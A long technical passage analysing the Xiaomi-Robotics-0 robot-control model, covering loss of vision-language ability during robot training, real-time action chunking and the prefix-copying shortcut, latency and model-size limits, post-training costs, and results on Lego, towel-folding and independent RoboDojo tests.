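Zhou and colleagues go further and call the forgetting "spurious". They added short reasoning sentences, all built from a fixed template, to the robot data. A model trained with these sentences from the start scored modestly on general benchmarks, while the model trained without them scored zero. The sentences contained little new knowledge, so the model trained with them must have kept some of what the original VLM knew. But the sentences may have prevented the loss instead of reversing it, so the experiment doesn't show that the model that scored zero still had the knowledge.

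OpenVLA lost more on traffic signs than on colours, which suggests that the form of its answers was not the only problem. A problem with form alone should have affected both equally. The model probably stops answering properly and also loses some knowledge that the robot data never require.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) explains that a single test can't distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge a model still has but fails to use, because a different prompt or brief training on a few old examples sometimes restores an ability. One could test Xiaomi's zero-scoring version by training it for a few hundred steps on images with text. If it quickly returned to Qwen's level, including on topics absent from those examples, that would suggest that most of the knowledge was still there. But that version isn't among the six published checkpoints, so an outside laboratory would first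 have to train its own.

A model can score zero on these tests and still control a robot well. π0.5 is one of the strongest open models for robot control, yet Cai and colleagues measured 0.0 for it on both ERQA and POPE. A robot that handles towels never has to write a sentence, but its model's keys and values must distinguish a towel from a tray, which a benchmark of written answers measures only indirectly. Cai and colleagues report only these written tests for the version without image-text data, so their results don't show whether the data helped the robot.

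Other studies have produced conflicting results on whether adding image-text data to robot training helps. Driess and colleagues found that it made a robot better at following instructions about unfamiliar objects. Zhou and colleagues found that mixing in one image-text sample for every three robot samples sharply reduced success on real tasks. Zhou's group used only 54,000 image-text pairs and a much smaller VLM, which may explain the difference.

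The ratio alone doesn't determine how much general ability a model keeps, either. Yu and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data equally and still saw large losses on general benchmarks, while Xiaomi kept most of Qwen's ability with a one-to-six ratio. The size of Xiaomi's collection, 80 million samples, may explain the difference, but nobody has tested this directly.

### When post-training unfreezes the VLM

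All the scores in Xiaomi's table are from the end of pre-training. In post-training, Xiaomi trains only on recordings from the target robot. Xiaomi also unfreezes the VLM, at least for synchronous execution, where the robot waits while the model computes. This is close to the training that produced the scores of zero. For towel folding, post-training lasts 80,000 steps of 2,048 samples each, about 164 million in total, which is an eighth as many as in pre-training.

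Training may damage the VLM less this time because the action module is no longer random, so its errors should better indicate what the VLM needs to change. The VLM has also already learned to represent movement. But none of the post-training data trains it to answer questions, and π0.5 shows that using image-text data earlier in training doesn't guarantee that the VLM will keep that ability.

Later work suggests that some loss of vision-language ability is hard to avoid even when image-text data stay in the training mixture. In *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on more than 5,000 hours of robot data. Image-text data made up 37% of the tokens the model learned to predict. Its ERQA score fell from 47.3 to 41.0 and its MMMU score from 58.6 to 53.1. Both scores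 fell early in training and then partly recovered, so a test halfway through could have been misleading.

Keeping some old data also helps preserve robot skills. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes teaching π0 ten simulated tasks in sequence. Without old data, success on earlier tasks fell by about 70 percentage points on one set of tasks. When the researchers mixed in a fifth of the data from each earlier task, success didn't fall at all. Even 2% limited the loss to 10 to 20 points, and skills that seemed lost came back after a few steps of retraining.

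A developer can also repair a model afterwards. Aissi and colleagues took the difference between π0.5's weights and those of the original PaliGemma, split it into many components, and learned how much of each to keep. On VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs, the score rose from 8.2 to 48.7, close to PaliGemma's 53.8. Average success on three sets of LIBERO tasks fell only from 91% to 90%.

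Much of the change that had ruined π0.5's answers was therefore unnecessary for those movements. The repair restores part of the original weights, so it doesn't show whether the knowledge had survived inside π0.5. Simply averaging the weights doesn't work. When Aissi and colleagues averaged PaliGemma's weights with those of the token-based version of π0, success on LIBERO fell to zero.

Running POPE on any of the five simulation checkpoints would be an easy way to check whether Xiaomi's model needs such a repair, as long as the published files still include the layer that outputs text. Comparing the result with the 88.5 from before post-training would show how much the extra training lowered the score.

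## Keeping the robot moving while the model computes

*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* takes 80 milliseconds to compute each chunk on an RTX 4090, or 2.4 of the towel robot's 33.3-millisecond control steps. The robot can switch to a new chunk only at the start of a step, so the delay is three steps in practice. Faster software therefore shortens the delay only in whole steps. Cutting the computation time to 70 milliseconds would leave the delay at three steps, while cutting it to 66 would reduce the delay to two.

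### What waiting costs

Suppose that in synchronous execution the robot carries out 15 of the 30 movements in each chunk, then waits for the next chunk. The 15 movements take 500 milliseconds and the wait takes 80, so the robot is idle about 14% of the time. Carrying out all 30 movements would cut the idle time to 7%, but the robot would be working from older images. Carrying out only five would let it work from more recent images but raise the idle time to 32%.

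The pauses also change the motion itself. If a robot stops twice a second while flinging a towel open, the towel falls differently than it would in one continuous swing. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) compared a robot that paused with one that didn't on six real two-armed tasks. The robot without pauses progressed faster even after they subtracted the pauses from the other robot's time, because it made fewer mistakes and retried less.

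### From one chunk to the next

In asynchronous execution, the robot keeps moving while the model computes. Here is the handover for chunks of 30 movements, with 15 steps before each new computation, a three-step delay and an action prefix of three movements. The movements in each chunk are numbered from 0.

1. The robot carries out movements 0 to 14 of chunk A.
2. At the start of step 15, the cameras supply new images and the computer starts on chunk B. It copies movements 15, 16 and 17 of chunk A into the first three places of chunk B. These copies are the action prefix.
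3. The robot carries out movements 15, 16 and 17 of chunk A while the model computes.
4. Chunk B is ready before step 18 begins. Its movements 0, 1 and 2 belong to moments that have already passed, so the robot skips them and starts with **movement 3**, the fourth in the chunk.
5. The robot continues to movement 14 of chunk B, and the computer then starts on chunk C.

Movements 18 to 29 of chunk A reach the motors only if the computation runs late.

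The prefix can be longer than the delay but not shorter. With a prefix of six, movements 3 to 5 of chunk B would repeat movements 18 to 20 of chunk A, and the first new movement would be number 6. The extra length protects against a slow computation but delays the robot's reaction by another 100 milliseconds.

Removing the pauses shortens the worst-case reaction time only slightly. In the worst case, a towel slips just after the cameras have supplied their images. A robot that waits must then finish the current computation, carry out the resulting movements and compute again, as *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out. With the numbers above, this takes 80 + 500 + 80 = 660 milliseconds. In the asynchronous timeline, the next images come 15 steps later and the new chunk takes over three steps after that, for a total of 600 milliseconds. For the robot to react much sooner, the computer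 would have to start each computation as soon as the last one ended. The worst case would then be six steps, or 200 milliseconds.

### Real-time chunking

Without a prefix, chunk B can begin far from where chunk A left off. Each chunk starts from new random noise, so A might steer the robot to the left of an obstacle and B to the right. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* reports that when a robot switched directly from one chunk to the next, the command for one joint jumped by 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees, in roughly one step. Averaging the two chunks does not solve the problem. With 100 milliseconds of added delay, it made Black, Galliker and Levine's robot oscillate so strongly that it triggered the robot's protective stop.

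Their own method, real-time chunking, borrows from inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture to fit the rest. It needs no retraining. At each refinement step, the computer estimates the finished chunk and pushes the direction *v* towards the old plan:

$$\hat a = \tilde a + (1-\tau)\,v$$

$$v' = v + \min\!\left(\beta,\ \frac{\tau^2+(1-\tau)^2}{\tau(1-\tau)}\right)\big[W \odot (a^{\text{old}} - \hat a)\big]^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \hat a}{\partial \tilde a}$$

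Here ã is the unfinished chunk, â is the estimate of the finished one, and *a*^old is the old plan. β caps the push, and Black and colleagues set it to 5. The last factor describes how the estimate responds to small changes in ã.

In the earlier example, a value has reached −0.18 at τ = 0.4 and the direction is 0.8. The estimated end point is −0.18 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.30. If the old plan had 0.10 there, the difference is −0.20. The fraction is about 2.17, so with *W* and the last factor both set to 1, the push is −0.43 and the new direction is 0.37. The next value is −0.11 instead of −0.02.

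*W* determines how closely each movement has to follow the old plan. In the timeline above, it would be 1 for movements 0 to 2, about 0.81 for movement 3, 0.22 for movement 8 and 0 from movement 15 on. The intermediate weights help chunk B keep to the same route as chunk A, because the first three movements alone may not be enough to determine the route.

With this method, the robot worked just as fast when Black and colleagues added 200 milliseconds of delay, while the robot that paused became steadily slower.

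Calculating the last factor in the formula adds time because it requires a backward pass through the action module at every refinement step. This raised the computation time for π0.5 from 76 to 97 milliseconds on an RTX 4090. Others found proportionally larger increases. Tang and colleagues measured a rise from 32.3 to 54.2 milliseconds, and *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports a factor of 1.79. At these ratios, Xiaomi's 80 milliseconds would become 102 to 143 milliseconds, or four to five control steps instead of three.

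### Moving the prefix into training

Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, avoid the extra computation by teaching the model to continue a prefix. They make three changes to flow matching:

1. The first *d* movements of each training chunk stay exactly as recorded, and only the rest receive noise.
2. The progress value τ can differ between movements. It is 1 for the prefix, which marks those movements as finished.
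3. The loss covers only the movements after the prefix.

The delay *d* is drawn at random during training because it varies on a real robot. Action modules with adaptive normalisation, like Xiaomi's, need almost no modification for this training, since the scale and shift can differ from token to token.

On a real robot that built boxes and made espresso, the new version did about as well as the original, and the total delay fell from 135 to 108 milliseconds. In simulation, it did better than the original at delays of two steps or more, and slightly worse at shorter ones. It is less flexible because it uses only the committed movements from the old plan, and because the developer has to choose a suitable range of delays before training. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) addresses the first limitation by adding a stretch of softly guided movements between the committed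 movements and those the model generates freely.

Xiaomi follows the training-time version and draws the prefix length from 0 to 6 steps. A length of 0 covers the case where the robot has just started and has no earlier chunk to continue.

### An easy way to be nearly right

Successive movements are similar, so a prefix is a good guide to what comes next. Suppose a gripper's last three positions were 100, 103 and 106 millimetres. A good guess for the next is 109, and if the gripper keeps moving, 136 is a reasonable guess for ten steps after the last position.

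In training, the prefix and the movements after it come from the same recording, so this guess is usually close, and the model can remove most of its error without using the camera images. The guess fails when something unexpected happens, such as a towel slipping or a second layer coming up with the first. A robot most needs its cameras at these moments, but they make up a small part of the data. In Xiaomi's towel tests, a robot trained with a plain prefix sometimes kept repeating a failed fling.

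The causal attention that Xiaomi used in pre-training makes this easier, because it lets even movement 29 read the prefix directly.

### Four changes to discourage copying

Cai and colleagues describe three remedies in their paper, and Xiaomi's project page adds a fourth.

**A position offset.** The action module marks the order of its tokens with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The comparison between two tokens then depends on the distance between their positions *m* and *n*:

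$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k) = q \cdot R_{n-m}\,k$$

Xiaomi adds 10 to the position indices of the noisy movements. If the sink is at position 0, the state at 1 and a prefix of three committed movements at 2 to 4, the first noisy movement is at 15 instead of 5. It is then 11 positions from the end of the prefix instead of 1, while neighbouring noisy movements are still 1 apart. The model can use this gap to tell committed movements from noisy ones, but the offset alone doesn't stop it from copying the prefix.

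**The Λ-shape mask.** An attention mask determines which tokens a token may read. With Xiaomi's mask, a noisy movement can read the VLM's cache, the sink, the state and the movements of the previous *w* timesteps. For two movements *i* and *j*, the rule is

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i - w \le j \le i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where 1 means that *i* may read *j*, assuming that each movement can also read itself. The paper's main text doesn't give *w*. With an illustrative window of *w* = 2, a chunk of eight movements and a prefix of three, the mask looks like this:

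| Noisy movement | Cache, sink, state | 0 (prefix) | 1 (prefix) | 2 (prefix) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The column on the left and the diagonal band form the two strokes of the Greek letter Λ. Movements 3 and 4 can attend to the end of the prefix, so the motion continues smoothly. Movements 5 to 7 can't, so they depend more on the images and the instruction.

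The mask also makes the position offset clearer. Any noisy movement is at least 11 positions from the prefix and at most *w* positions from the other noisy movements it can read, so the two ranges of distances never overlap if *w* is 10 or less.

**Loss weights.** When a training example has a prefix, Xiaomi compares the model's current prediction with the recorded movements and gives larger errors more weight. Suppose copying the prefix works well in nine examples, with an error of 0.1 each, and badly in a tenth, with an error of 0.9. If the weights were proportional to the errors, the tenth example would have half the total weight instead of a tenth. The method could also give too much weight to recordings in which the operator made a mistake, since the model can't predict mistakes well either.

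Xiaomi randomly hides some of the prefix movements during training but always keeps the last few visible. This makes the prefix less dependable, so training should push the model to use the cameras more. But the model could still continue the motion in a straight line, because two visible positions are enough to work out a speed. The masking rate isn't on the project page.

### What still gets past the mask

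The mask weakens the shortcut without removing it. This is a derivation from the structure of the network rather than an experimental result.

The table above shows what a token can read in one layer, but the action module has 16 layers, so information from the prefix can reach movements that can't read it directly. Movement 7 is an example. In the first layer, movement 4 reads prefix movement 2. In the second, movement 6 reads movement 4, which now contains some information from the prefix. In the third, movement 7 reads movement 6 and receives some of that information.

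In general, information can travel *w* timesteps per layer, so after *n* layers it can reach

$$\text{last prefix movement} + n \times w$$

In Xiaomi's chunk of 30, the final movement is number 29, counting from 0. With *w* = 2, information from a three-movement prefix needs 14 layers to reach it, and the module has 16. With *w* = 1, the information would get only as far as movement 18 in one pass. But the module runs five times, and each pass starts from values that the previous one changed, so the information would reach the end of the chunk in the second pass.

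The indirect route is harder to use because the information has to compete at each stage with the images, the instruction and nearby movements, and the network has to learn to pass it on. Copying is therefore no longer the easiest way to reduce the error. The sink and the state can't act as relays because they come before the prefix, and causal attention only allows them to attend to earlier positions. Every movement can get the arms' position from the state, but not the direction they were moving in, unless the state includes speeds.

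A developer could measure how much the prefix affects movements 10 to 29 by changing it slightly, keeping the images, state and starting noise the same, and checking how far those movements shift.

### Correcting the state instead

Tang and colleagues' method, VLASH, replaces the robot's current state in the model's input with an estimate of its state when the new chunk takes over, and uses no prefix. If the current state is *s* and the robot will make two more position changes, *a*₁ and *a*₂, before the handover, the model receives *s* + *a*₁ + *a*₂. If the commands are target positions, the last one before the handover is the estimate. The images are still old, but the first new movement starts from the right place.

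They found that existing VLAs make little use of the state, so this doesn't work without training. During training, they pair each image with states and movements from several later moments. Since the image is the same each time, the model has to use the state to tell which movements to produce.

In a ping-pong test, a robot using VLASH returned 11 of 20 serves. Robots using synchronous execution, plain switching and the original real-time chunking returned none. On LIBERO, where little changes during a delay, π0.5 with VLASH scored 97.1% with a two-step delay and 94.6% with a three-step delay, compared with 96.8% when the simulation waited for the model.

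Xiaomi could easily add this to its model, since only the action module receives the state. It would also give the model less to copy, because a single position contains no information about speed. But a prefix shows how the arms are moving at the handover, which helps the model avoid a sudden change of speed.

### What happened with T-shirts

*Toward Real-Time VLAs* describes the closest test to towel folding, in which the same two-armed robot with π0.5 tried to fold a T-shirt 30 times with each of six methods.

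| Method | How it joins chunks | Successes | Mean time | Computations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legato | Learns to extend the current plan | 29 | 74 s | 2 |
| VLASH | Estimates the state at the handover | 28 | 78 s | 2 |
| Temporal smoothing | Blends the end of one chunk with the start of the next | 23 | 94 s | 3 |
| Training-time real-time chunking | Continues a fixed prefix | 19 | 129 s | 1 |
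| Plain switching | No adjustment | 19 | 124 s | 1 |
| Original real-time chunking | Steers generation towards the old plan | 18 | 134 s | 3 |

*Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) introduces Legato, which builds continuation into flow matching, so generation starts partly from the plan the robot is already following instead of from noise alone.

The method that Xiaomi built on did no better than plain switching here. But Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that it was the most robust of the methods that change how the model is trained. Agouzoul tested four methods in simulation, including VLASH but not Legato, with delays of up to 20 steps.

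The settings may explain much of the disagreement. In the T-shirt test, each method ran at the rate that had worked best in preliminary trials, so training-time real-time chunking computed a new chunk only once a second, while Legato computed two. The joint commands from training-time real-time chunking also still jumped at some handovers, which suggests that the prefix didn't always match the actual delay. Neither study included Xiaomi's mask or its other remedies, so they don't show how Xiaomi's version compares with Legato or VLASH.

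*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) is closer to Xiaomi's fourth remedy. It trains a model on chunks in which some movements are known and others are missing or disturbed, so the model learns to correct a plan as well as continue it.

### Making the delay shorter

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed*, cut the time π0 takes to compute a chunk with three cameras from 113.9 to 36.8 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, without retraining. Much of the original time was overhead, because the graphics card runs more than a thousand small programs for each chunk and the Python code can't launch them fast enough. Ma and colleagues recorded the whole sequence once and had the card replay it, which roughly halved the time. They then merged some operations and tuned the rest to the card. With the faster model, a gripper caught a falling pen in every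 attempt.

The order of such improvements matters. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (2026) reports that recording and compiling the program cut π0.5's inference time on an NVIDIA H100 from 111.6 to 34.0 milliseconds. Pruning the model's computation saved nothing before this step, because overhead masked the gain, but saved 3.3 milliseconds once the overhead was gone.

Xiaomi's model may have less to gain from better software. By the earlier estimate, it needs about 10.7 trillion operations per chunk if the images and instruction come to 1,000 tokens. An RTX 4090 can perform about 165 trillion operations a second, so the arithmetic would take 65 milliseconds. Reading the action module's parameters five times adds almost 3 milliseconds, for a total of 68. Saving a control step would require 66.7 milliseconds, so even perfect software would leave the delay at three steps. Smaller images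 would help more because they would reduce the arithmetic.

Some delay also comes from outside the model. On the T-shirt robot, an image was about 50 milliseconds old when it reached the computer, and the motors took another 15 milliseconds to respond to a command. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes a small model that takes 7.4 milliseconds to run on an RTX 4090. At that speed, the cameras, communication and motors are likely to limit the robot more than the model does.

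### How large the VLM can be

A larger VLM takes longer to process the images, and the new chunk has to arrive before two things run out: the prefix, which Xiaomi trains up to six steps, and the remaining movements of the old chunk. For the timeline above, the longest acceptable delay is

$$\min(6,\ 30 - 15) \times 33.3 \approx 200 \text{ milliseconds.}$$

Network and other overhead takes up some of this time. For the original real-time chunking, Black, Galliker and Levine measured 11 milliseconds of overhead on a fixed robot and 42 on a mobile one, which leaves the model between 158 and 189 milliseconds.

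*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* estimates that delay grows roughly in proportion to model size. If Xiaomi's 80-millisecond delay scales this way, the whole model could grow from 4.7 billion to between 9 and 11 billion parameters, nearly all of them in the VLM, before the delay became too long to keep the robot moving. At two bytes each, 11 billion parameters take up 22 of the 24 gigabytes on an RTX 4090, so the card would run out of memory at about the same model size.

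Staying within the current three steps is a much stricter requirement. After 11 milliseconds of overhead, it leaves room for about 5.2 billion parameters, so Qwen3-VL-4B is already close to the limit. A VLM twice as large would need about five steps. The robot could still move without pauses, but it would react later, and the action module would have a longer prefix to copy.

Slow software uses up the same budget. Sujit and colleagues report that Xiaomi-Robotics-0 takes 170 milliseconds on an A100. At 30 commands a second, that is six steps when rounded up, not counting network delay.

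*Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) tested another model with four sizes of VLM on an RTX 4090 and measured total delays from 103 to 243 milliseconds. At 30 commands a second, Xiaomi's six steps last 200 milliseconds. The second-largest VLM, with a delay of 183 milliseconds, would just fit within them, while the largest would need eight steps.

DASH avoids the limit by running the two parts at different rates. The action module uses the VLM's most recent output instead of waiting for a new one, and it trains on outdated inputs to learn to handle them. This training raised the success rate in simulation by 3.2 to 7.2 percentage points. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) separates the two parts further, with a VLM side that takes 319 milliseconds and an action side that takes under 5.

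Xiaomi-Robotics-0 would gain less from this, because its action module receives the camera images only through the VLM's cache. It could respond to new joint readings within a step or two, but it would have no information about a slipping towel until the VLM had processed the next images.

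## Adapting the model to a robot and testing it on real tasks

None of Xiaomi's published checkpoints can fold a towel, so a laboratory with its own robot has to record the task and post-train the model on the recordings. Xiaomi released the tools for this in April 2026. According to a BestHub summary of Xiaomi's announcement, they include the data-processing pipeline, the training scripts and the inference code.

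### Running a checkpoint

The model's inputs must have the same form in use as they had in training. If someone swaps the two wrist cameras, the software may run without an error message while the robot reaches for the wrong places. The steps are:

1. **Load a checkpoint.** For a new robot, that means the pre-trained one. It is worth running the LIBERO checkpoint in its simulator first, because that exposes installation faults before a real arm moves.
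2. **Arrange the camera views.** The images go in before the instruction, and their order has to match the order in training.
3. **Add the instruction,** worded like the labels on the demonstrations.
4. **Add the proprioceptive state,** with the joints and grippers in the same order and units as in training.
5. **Decode the actions.** The action module outputs T lists of numbers. Models of this kind usually train on rescaled movements, so the software has to reverse the scaling before it sends anything to the motors.

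The last step can go badly wrong if it uses constants from a different robot. Suppose training mapped movements of up to 10 centimetres onto the range from −1 to 1, so that an output of 0.3 means 3 centimetres. With constants from a robot whose limit was 20 centimetres, the arm would move 6 centimetres instead.

A consumer graphics card is enough to run the model. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran six open robot models in simulation and measured a peak of about 10.8 gigabytes of graphics memory for Xiaomi-Robotics-0, including 9.4 for the parameters. They rated its setup effort "High", as they did for four of the other five models. Each call took 25 milliseconds, compared with the 80 that Xiaomi reports for its real robot. Wang and colleagues didn't control for hardware or chunk length, and they list their Xiaomi entry as pending verification, so 80 is the safer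 number to plan with.

### Preparing demonstrations

A person steers the robot through the task many times while the computer records the camera images, the joint readings and the commands. Software then cuts each recording into training examples, one for almost every timestep. Each example pairs the images, instruction and robot state at that timestep with the next T movements as the answer. A one-minute towel fold at 30 timesteps a second yields nearly 1,800 examples, most of which overlap heavily.

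Timing matters as much as image quality. If a laboratory recorded demonstrations at 25 timesteps a second but sent the resulting commands at Xiaomi's rate of 30, its robot would move 20% faster than the people who demonstrated the task. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to resample the recordings to 30 timesteps a second or slow the robot's command rate to 25.

The recordings also have to show how to correct mistakes. On its project page, Xiaomi describes the Lego robot trying a different grasp after one fails, and the towel robot returning a surplus towel to the tray. Post-training teaches the model to imitate recordings, so the operators probably made such corrections themselves. For its LIBERO checkpoint, Xiaomi used demonstrations from which others had already removed the failed attempts. Removing failed attempts from real-robot recordings makes sense too, but cutting out every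 mistake would also remove the corrections.

### Choosing whether the robot may pause

For synchronous execution, the developer unfreezes the whole model and continues flow-matching training on the new recordings. Asynchronous post-training adds the action prefix and Xiaomi's methods for keeping the model from copying it. The synchronous version is simpler to start with and serves as a baseline for the asynchronous one.

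One asynchronous training run might even produce a checkpoint that works both with and without pauses. Some of Xiaomi's training examples have an empty prefix, so a robot could run the same checkpoint with pauses by always leaving the prefix empty. Xiaomi doesn't report trying this. If it samples the seven prefix lengths, from 0 to 6, equally often, only a seventh of the examples have an empty prefix.

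A laboratory whose total delay is longer than Xiaomi's six steps would have to train with longer prefixes.

### Training on Xiaomi's scale and on a smaller one

Cai and colleagues post-trained the model with a batch size of 2,048, so each parameter update used 2,048 examples. The clearest guide to a smaller run involves Xiaomi's next model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) describes how an outside group adapted that model to the whole-body controls of the G1 robot with a batch size of only 56.

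| Post-training run | Recordings | Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0, Lego | 338 hours | 2,048 | 40,000 | 82 million |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0, towels | 400 hours | 2,048 | 80,000 | 164 million |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, G1 robot | – | 56 | 70,000 | 3.9 million |

At 30 timesteps a second, the 338 hours of Lego recordings contain 36.5 million timesteps, and the 400 hours of towel recordings contain 43.2 million. If Xiaomi used all of them, training went through the Lego recordings about 2.2 times and the towel recordings about 3.8 times. A laboratory with 20 hours of recordings has 2.2 million timesteps, so training on 3.9 million examples would go through its recordings 1.8 times. The smaller schedule is therefore roughly in proportion to the smaller dataset. A small batch makes each adjustment to the model less reliable, so developers usually lower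 the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments.

Memory is the first obstacle. Xiaomi trained with AdamW, a method that keeps two running averages for every parameter. In the usual set-up, the parameters, their gradients, a more precise copy of the parameters and the two averages take up 16 bytes per parameter, or about 75 gigabytes for the whole model. Xiaomi also used DeepSpeed ZeRO-2, software that spreads everything except the working parameters over several cards. With eight cards, each would hold

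$$9.4 + \frac{14 \times 4.7}{8} \approx 17.6 \text{ gigabytes,}$$

plus the intermediate results of the calculation, which depend on the number of examples each card handles at once.

Someone with a single 24-gigabyte GPU could freeze the VLM and train only the action module, which needs about 13 gigabytes of memory, not counting intermediate results. The action module was pre-trained with a frozen VLM, so it already works this way, but a frozen VLM can't adapt to new cameras or a new task.

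Running the model once on a training example takes about 10.6 trillion operations by the earlier estimate, and training on it takes roughly three times as many. An NVIDIA H100, a data-centre card, might perform 400 trillion operations a second in practice. At that rate, Xiaomi's towel training would take one card about 150 days, or eight cards about 19. The schedule with a batch size of 56 would take one card less than four days.

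So a small laboratory can afford the computing. Recording 400 hours of demonstrations is harder, since it would take two people five weeks of full-time shifts at the controls, even with no breaks or rejected recordings.

### Taking Lego structures apart

In Xiaomi's first real-robot task, the robot takes Lego structures apart and sorts the bricks into bins by colour. Cai and colleagues used single structures of 5, 10 and 20 bricks, with three different configurations of each size and three trials per configuration. They also ran three trials with 34 bricks, some loose and some joined in twos and threes. That makes 30 trials and 417 bricks for each method.

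Xiaomi's researchers tested four methods: the full Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which moves without pausing; a synchronous version; a version trained with a plain prefix, using training-time real-time chunking; and π0.5, which also ran synchronously.

The success rate is the share of bricks that end up in the right bin, and the throughput is the number of correctly sorted bricks divided by the time taken. The two measures can rank robots differently. If one robot correctly sorts 18 of 20 bricks in four minutes and another sorts 19 in five, the second has the higher success rate (95% against 90%) but the lower throughput (3.8 bricks a minute against 4.5).

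In the tests, all four methods had similar success rates, with the two synchronous ones slightly ahead. The full method had the highest throughput, and Xiaomi's synchronous version was faster than π0.5.

Cai and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to less precise grasps. The asynchronous robots reacted more slowly, so the fingers sometimes gripped a brick in slightly the wrong place, tension built up between finger and brick, and the brick shot out of the workspace. A pause may help because a synchronous robot's arms stay where they were when the cameras took the images. An asynchronous robot's arms move for about a tenth of a second during that time, which can matter near a small brick.

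The faster robot is better for a factory that can tolerate losing an occasional brick, but a laboratory working with fragile or expensive parts should probably accept the slower robot's pauses.

### An hour of towels

For towel folding, each method got two continuous 30-minute runs with six different towels. An attempt that took more than two minutes counted as a failure. The full method folded 1.2 towels a minute, and the other three each folded about 1.

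Over an hour, this amounts to about 72 towels against 60. Cai and colleagues rounded the rates, so the real gap could be from about 6 to 18 towels. Two runs per method are too few to show how much the count varies between half-hours. If folds finished at random moments, a difference of 12 between two such counts would be ordinary. Folding times are more regular than that, so the advantage is more likely to be real than random timing would suggest, but its size is uncertain.

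The robot with the plain prefix sometimes picked up several layers of cloth at once. Flinging the towel then didn't flatten it, but the robot kept flinging it instead of taking a new grip. Cai and colleagues attribute this repetition to copying from the prefix. With the full method, the robot didn't get stuck this way.

Five such loops would explain the whole gap. At 1.2 towels a minute, a fold takes 50 seconds, so 60 successful folds take 50 minutes. That leaves 10 minutes of the hour for five failed attempts of two minutes each.

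The synchronous version spent about 7% to 14% of its time waiting, by the earlier estimate. Removing those waits would raise its throughput from 1 towel a minute to between 1.08 and 1.16, most of the way to 1.2. The plain-prefix robot had no waits either but was no faster than the synchronous one, so continuous motion raised throughput only once the robot also stopped getting stuck.

Xiaomi's remedies evidently helped with that, but Cai and colleagues tested them only together. The full method differs from the plain-prefix version in its position offset, attention mask and loss weights. Any one of these could be responsible for most of the improvement, so the results don't show which ones a laboratory could leave out to save time.

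### Xiaomi's head start over π0.5

The comparison with π0.5 has a different weakness. Cai and colleagues adapted π0.5 with its developers' own fine-tuning procedure and the same training settings they used for their own model, but Xiaomi's pre-training data already included all the in-house Lego and towel recordings, and π0.5's did not.

By the estimates above, Xiaomi's model and π0.5 each went through the towel recordings about 3.8 times in post-training. Xiaomi's model had also gone through them about 5.6 times in pre-training, if pre-training drew on all robot timesteps equally. Despite this extra training, its synchronous version folded towels no faster than π0.5. It did take Lego apart faster, but it is impossible to tell whether that was due to the architecture or the extra training.

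This doesn't affect the comparison among Xiaomi's three versions, which share the same pre-training. The evidence for Xiaomi's method of keeping the robot moving is therefore stronger than the evidence that its model beats π0.5. To test the second claim, someone would have to compare both models on a task neither has seen.

### Earbuds after 20 hours

In April 2026, Xiaomi post-trained the model on a new task, putting earbuds into their charging cases, but did not include a comparison. It used 20 hours of robot recordings, a twentieth of the towel data.

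The task needs great precision because each earbud is small, belongs in either the left or the right slot, and has less than a millimetre of clearance. According to BestHub, the case is also so smooth that an earbud slides on contact, which means the robot has to correct its aim during the insertion.

After training, the robot inserted three sets in a row without a failure, which is six insertions if a set is two earbuds. A robot that succeeds at 61% of insertions would manage six in a row in about one series out of twenty, and the chance of showing a perfect series would be higher if someone filmed several and picked the best. The demonstration makes it plausible that the model can learn a delicate new task from 20 hours of data, but it is weak evidence of how often the robot would fail over a working day.

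### What happened in other laboratories

The model did badly in the best independent test so far. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted ten robot models to three kinds of two-armed robot and tested each on 18 real tasks, six per robot. They recorded 100 demonstrations of every task and ran ten trials. Three people scored each trial without knowing which model controlled the robot, and gave partial credit for completed steps. Companies may not fund or operate the benchmark.

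| Robot | Xiaomi-Robotics-0: successes in 60 trials | Xiaomi-Robotics-0: mean score out of 100 | π0.5: successes in 60 trials | π0.5: mean score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARX X5 | 5 | 15.0 | 8 | 27.7 |
| Piper | 2 | 7.6 | 13 | 32.0 |
| Piper X | 0 | 1.2 | 2 | 9.1 |
| All three (180 trials) | 7 | 7.9 | 23 | 22.9 |

Xiaomi's model came fourth of the ten. Expert operators who steered the same robots by hand succeeded every time. π0.5 scored at least as high as Xiaomi's model on 17 of the 18 tasks. The exception was hanging up mugs, where Xiaomi's model scored 4 and π0.5 scored 0.

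One task was taking Lego apart with the Piper X. π0.5 succeeded in one of ten trials and scored 14.8, while Xiaomi's model never succeeded and scored 0.7. Xiaomi's pre-training included 338 hours of Lego recordings, but these evidently gave its model no useful advantage in this set-up.

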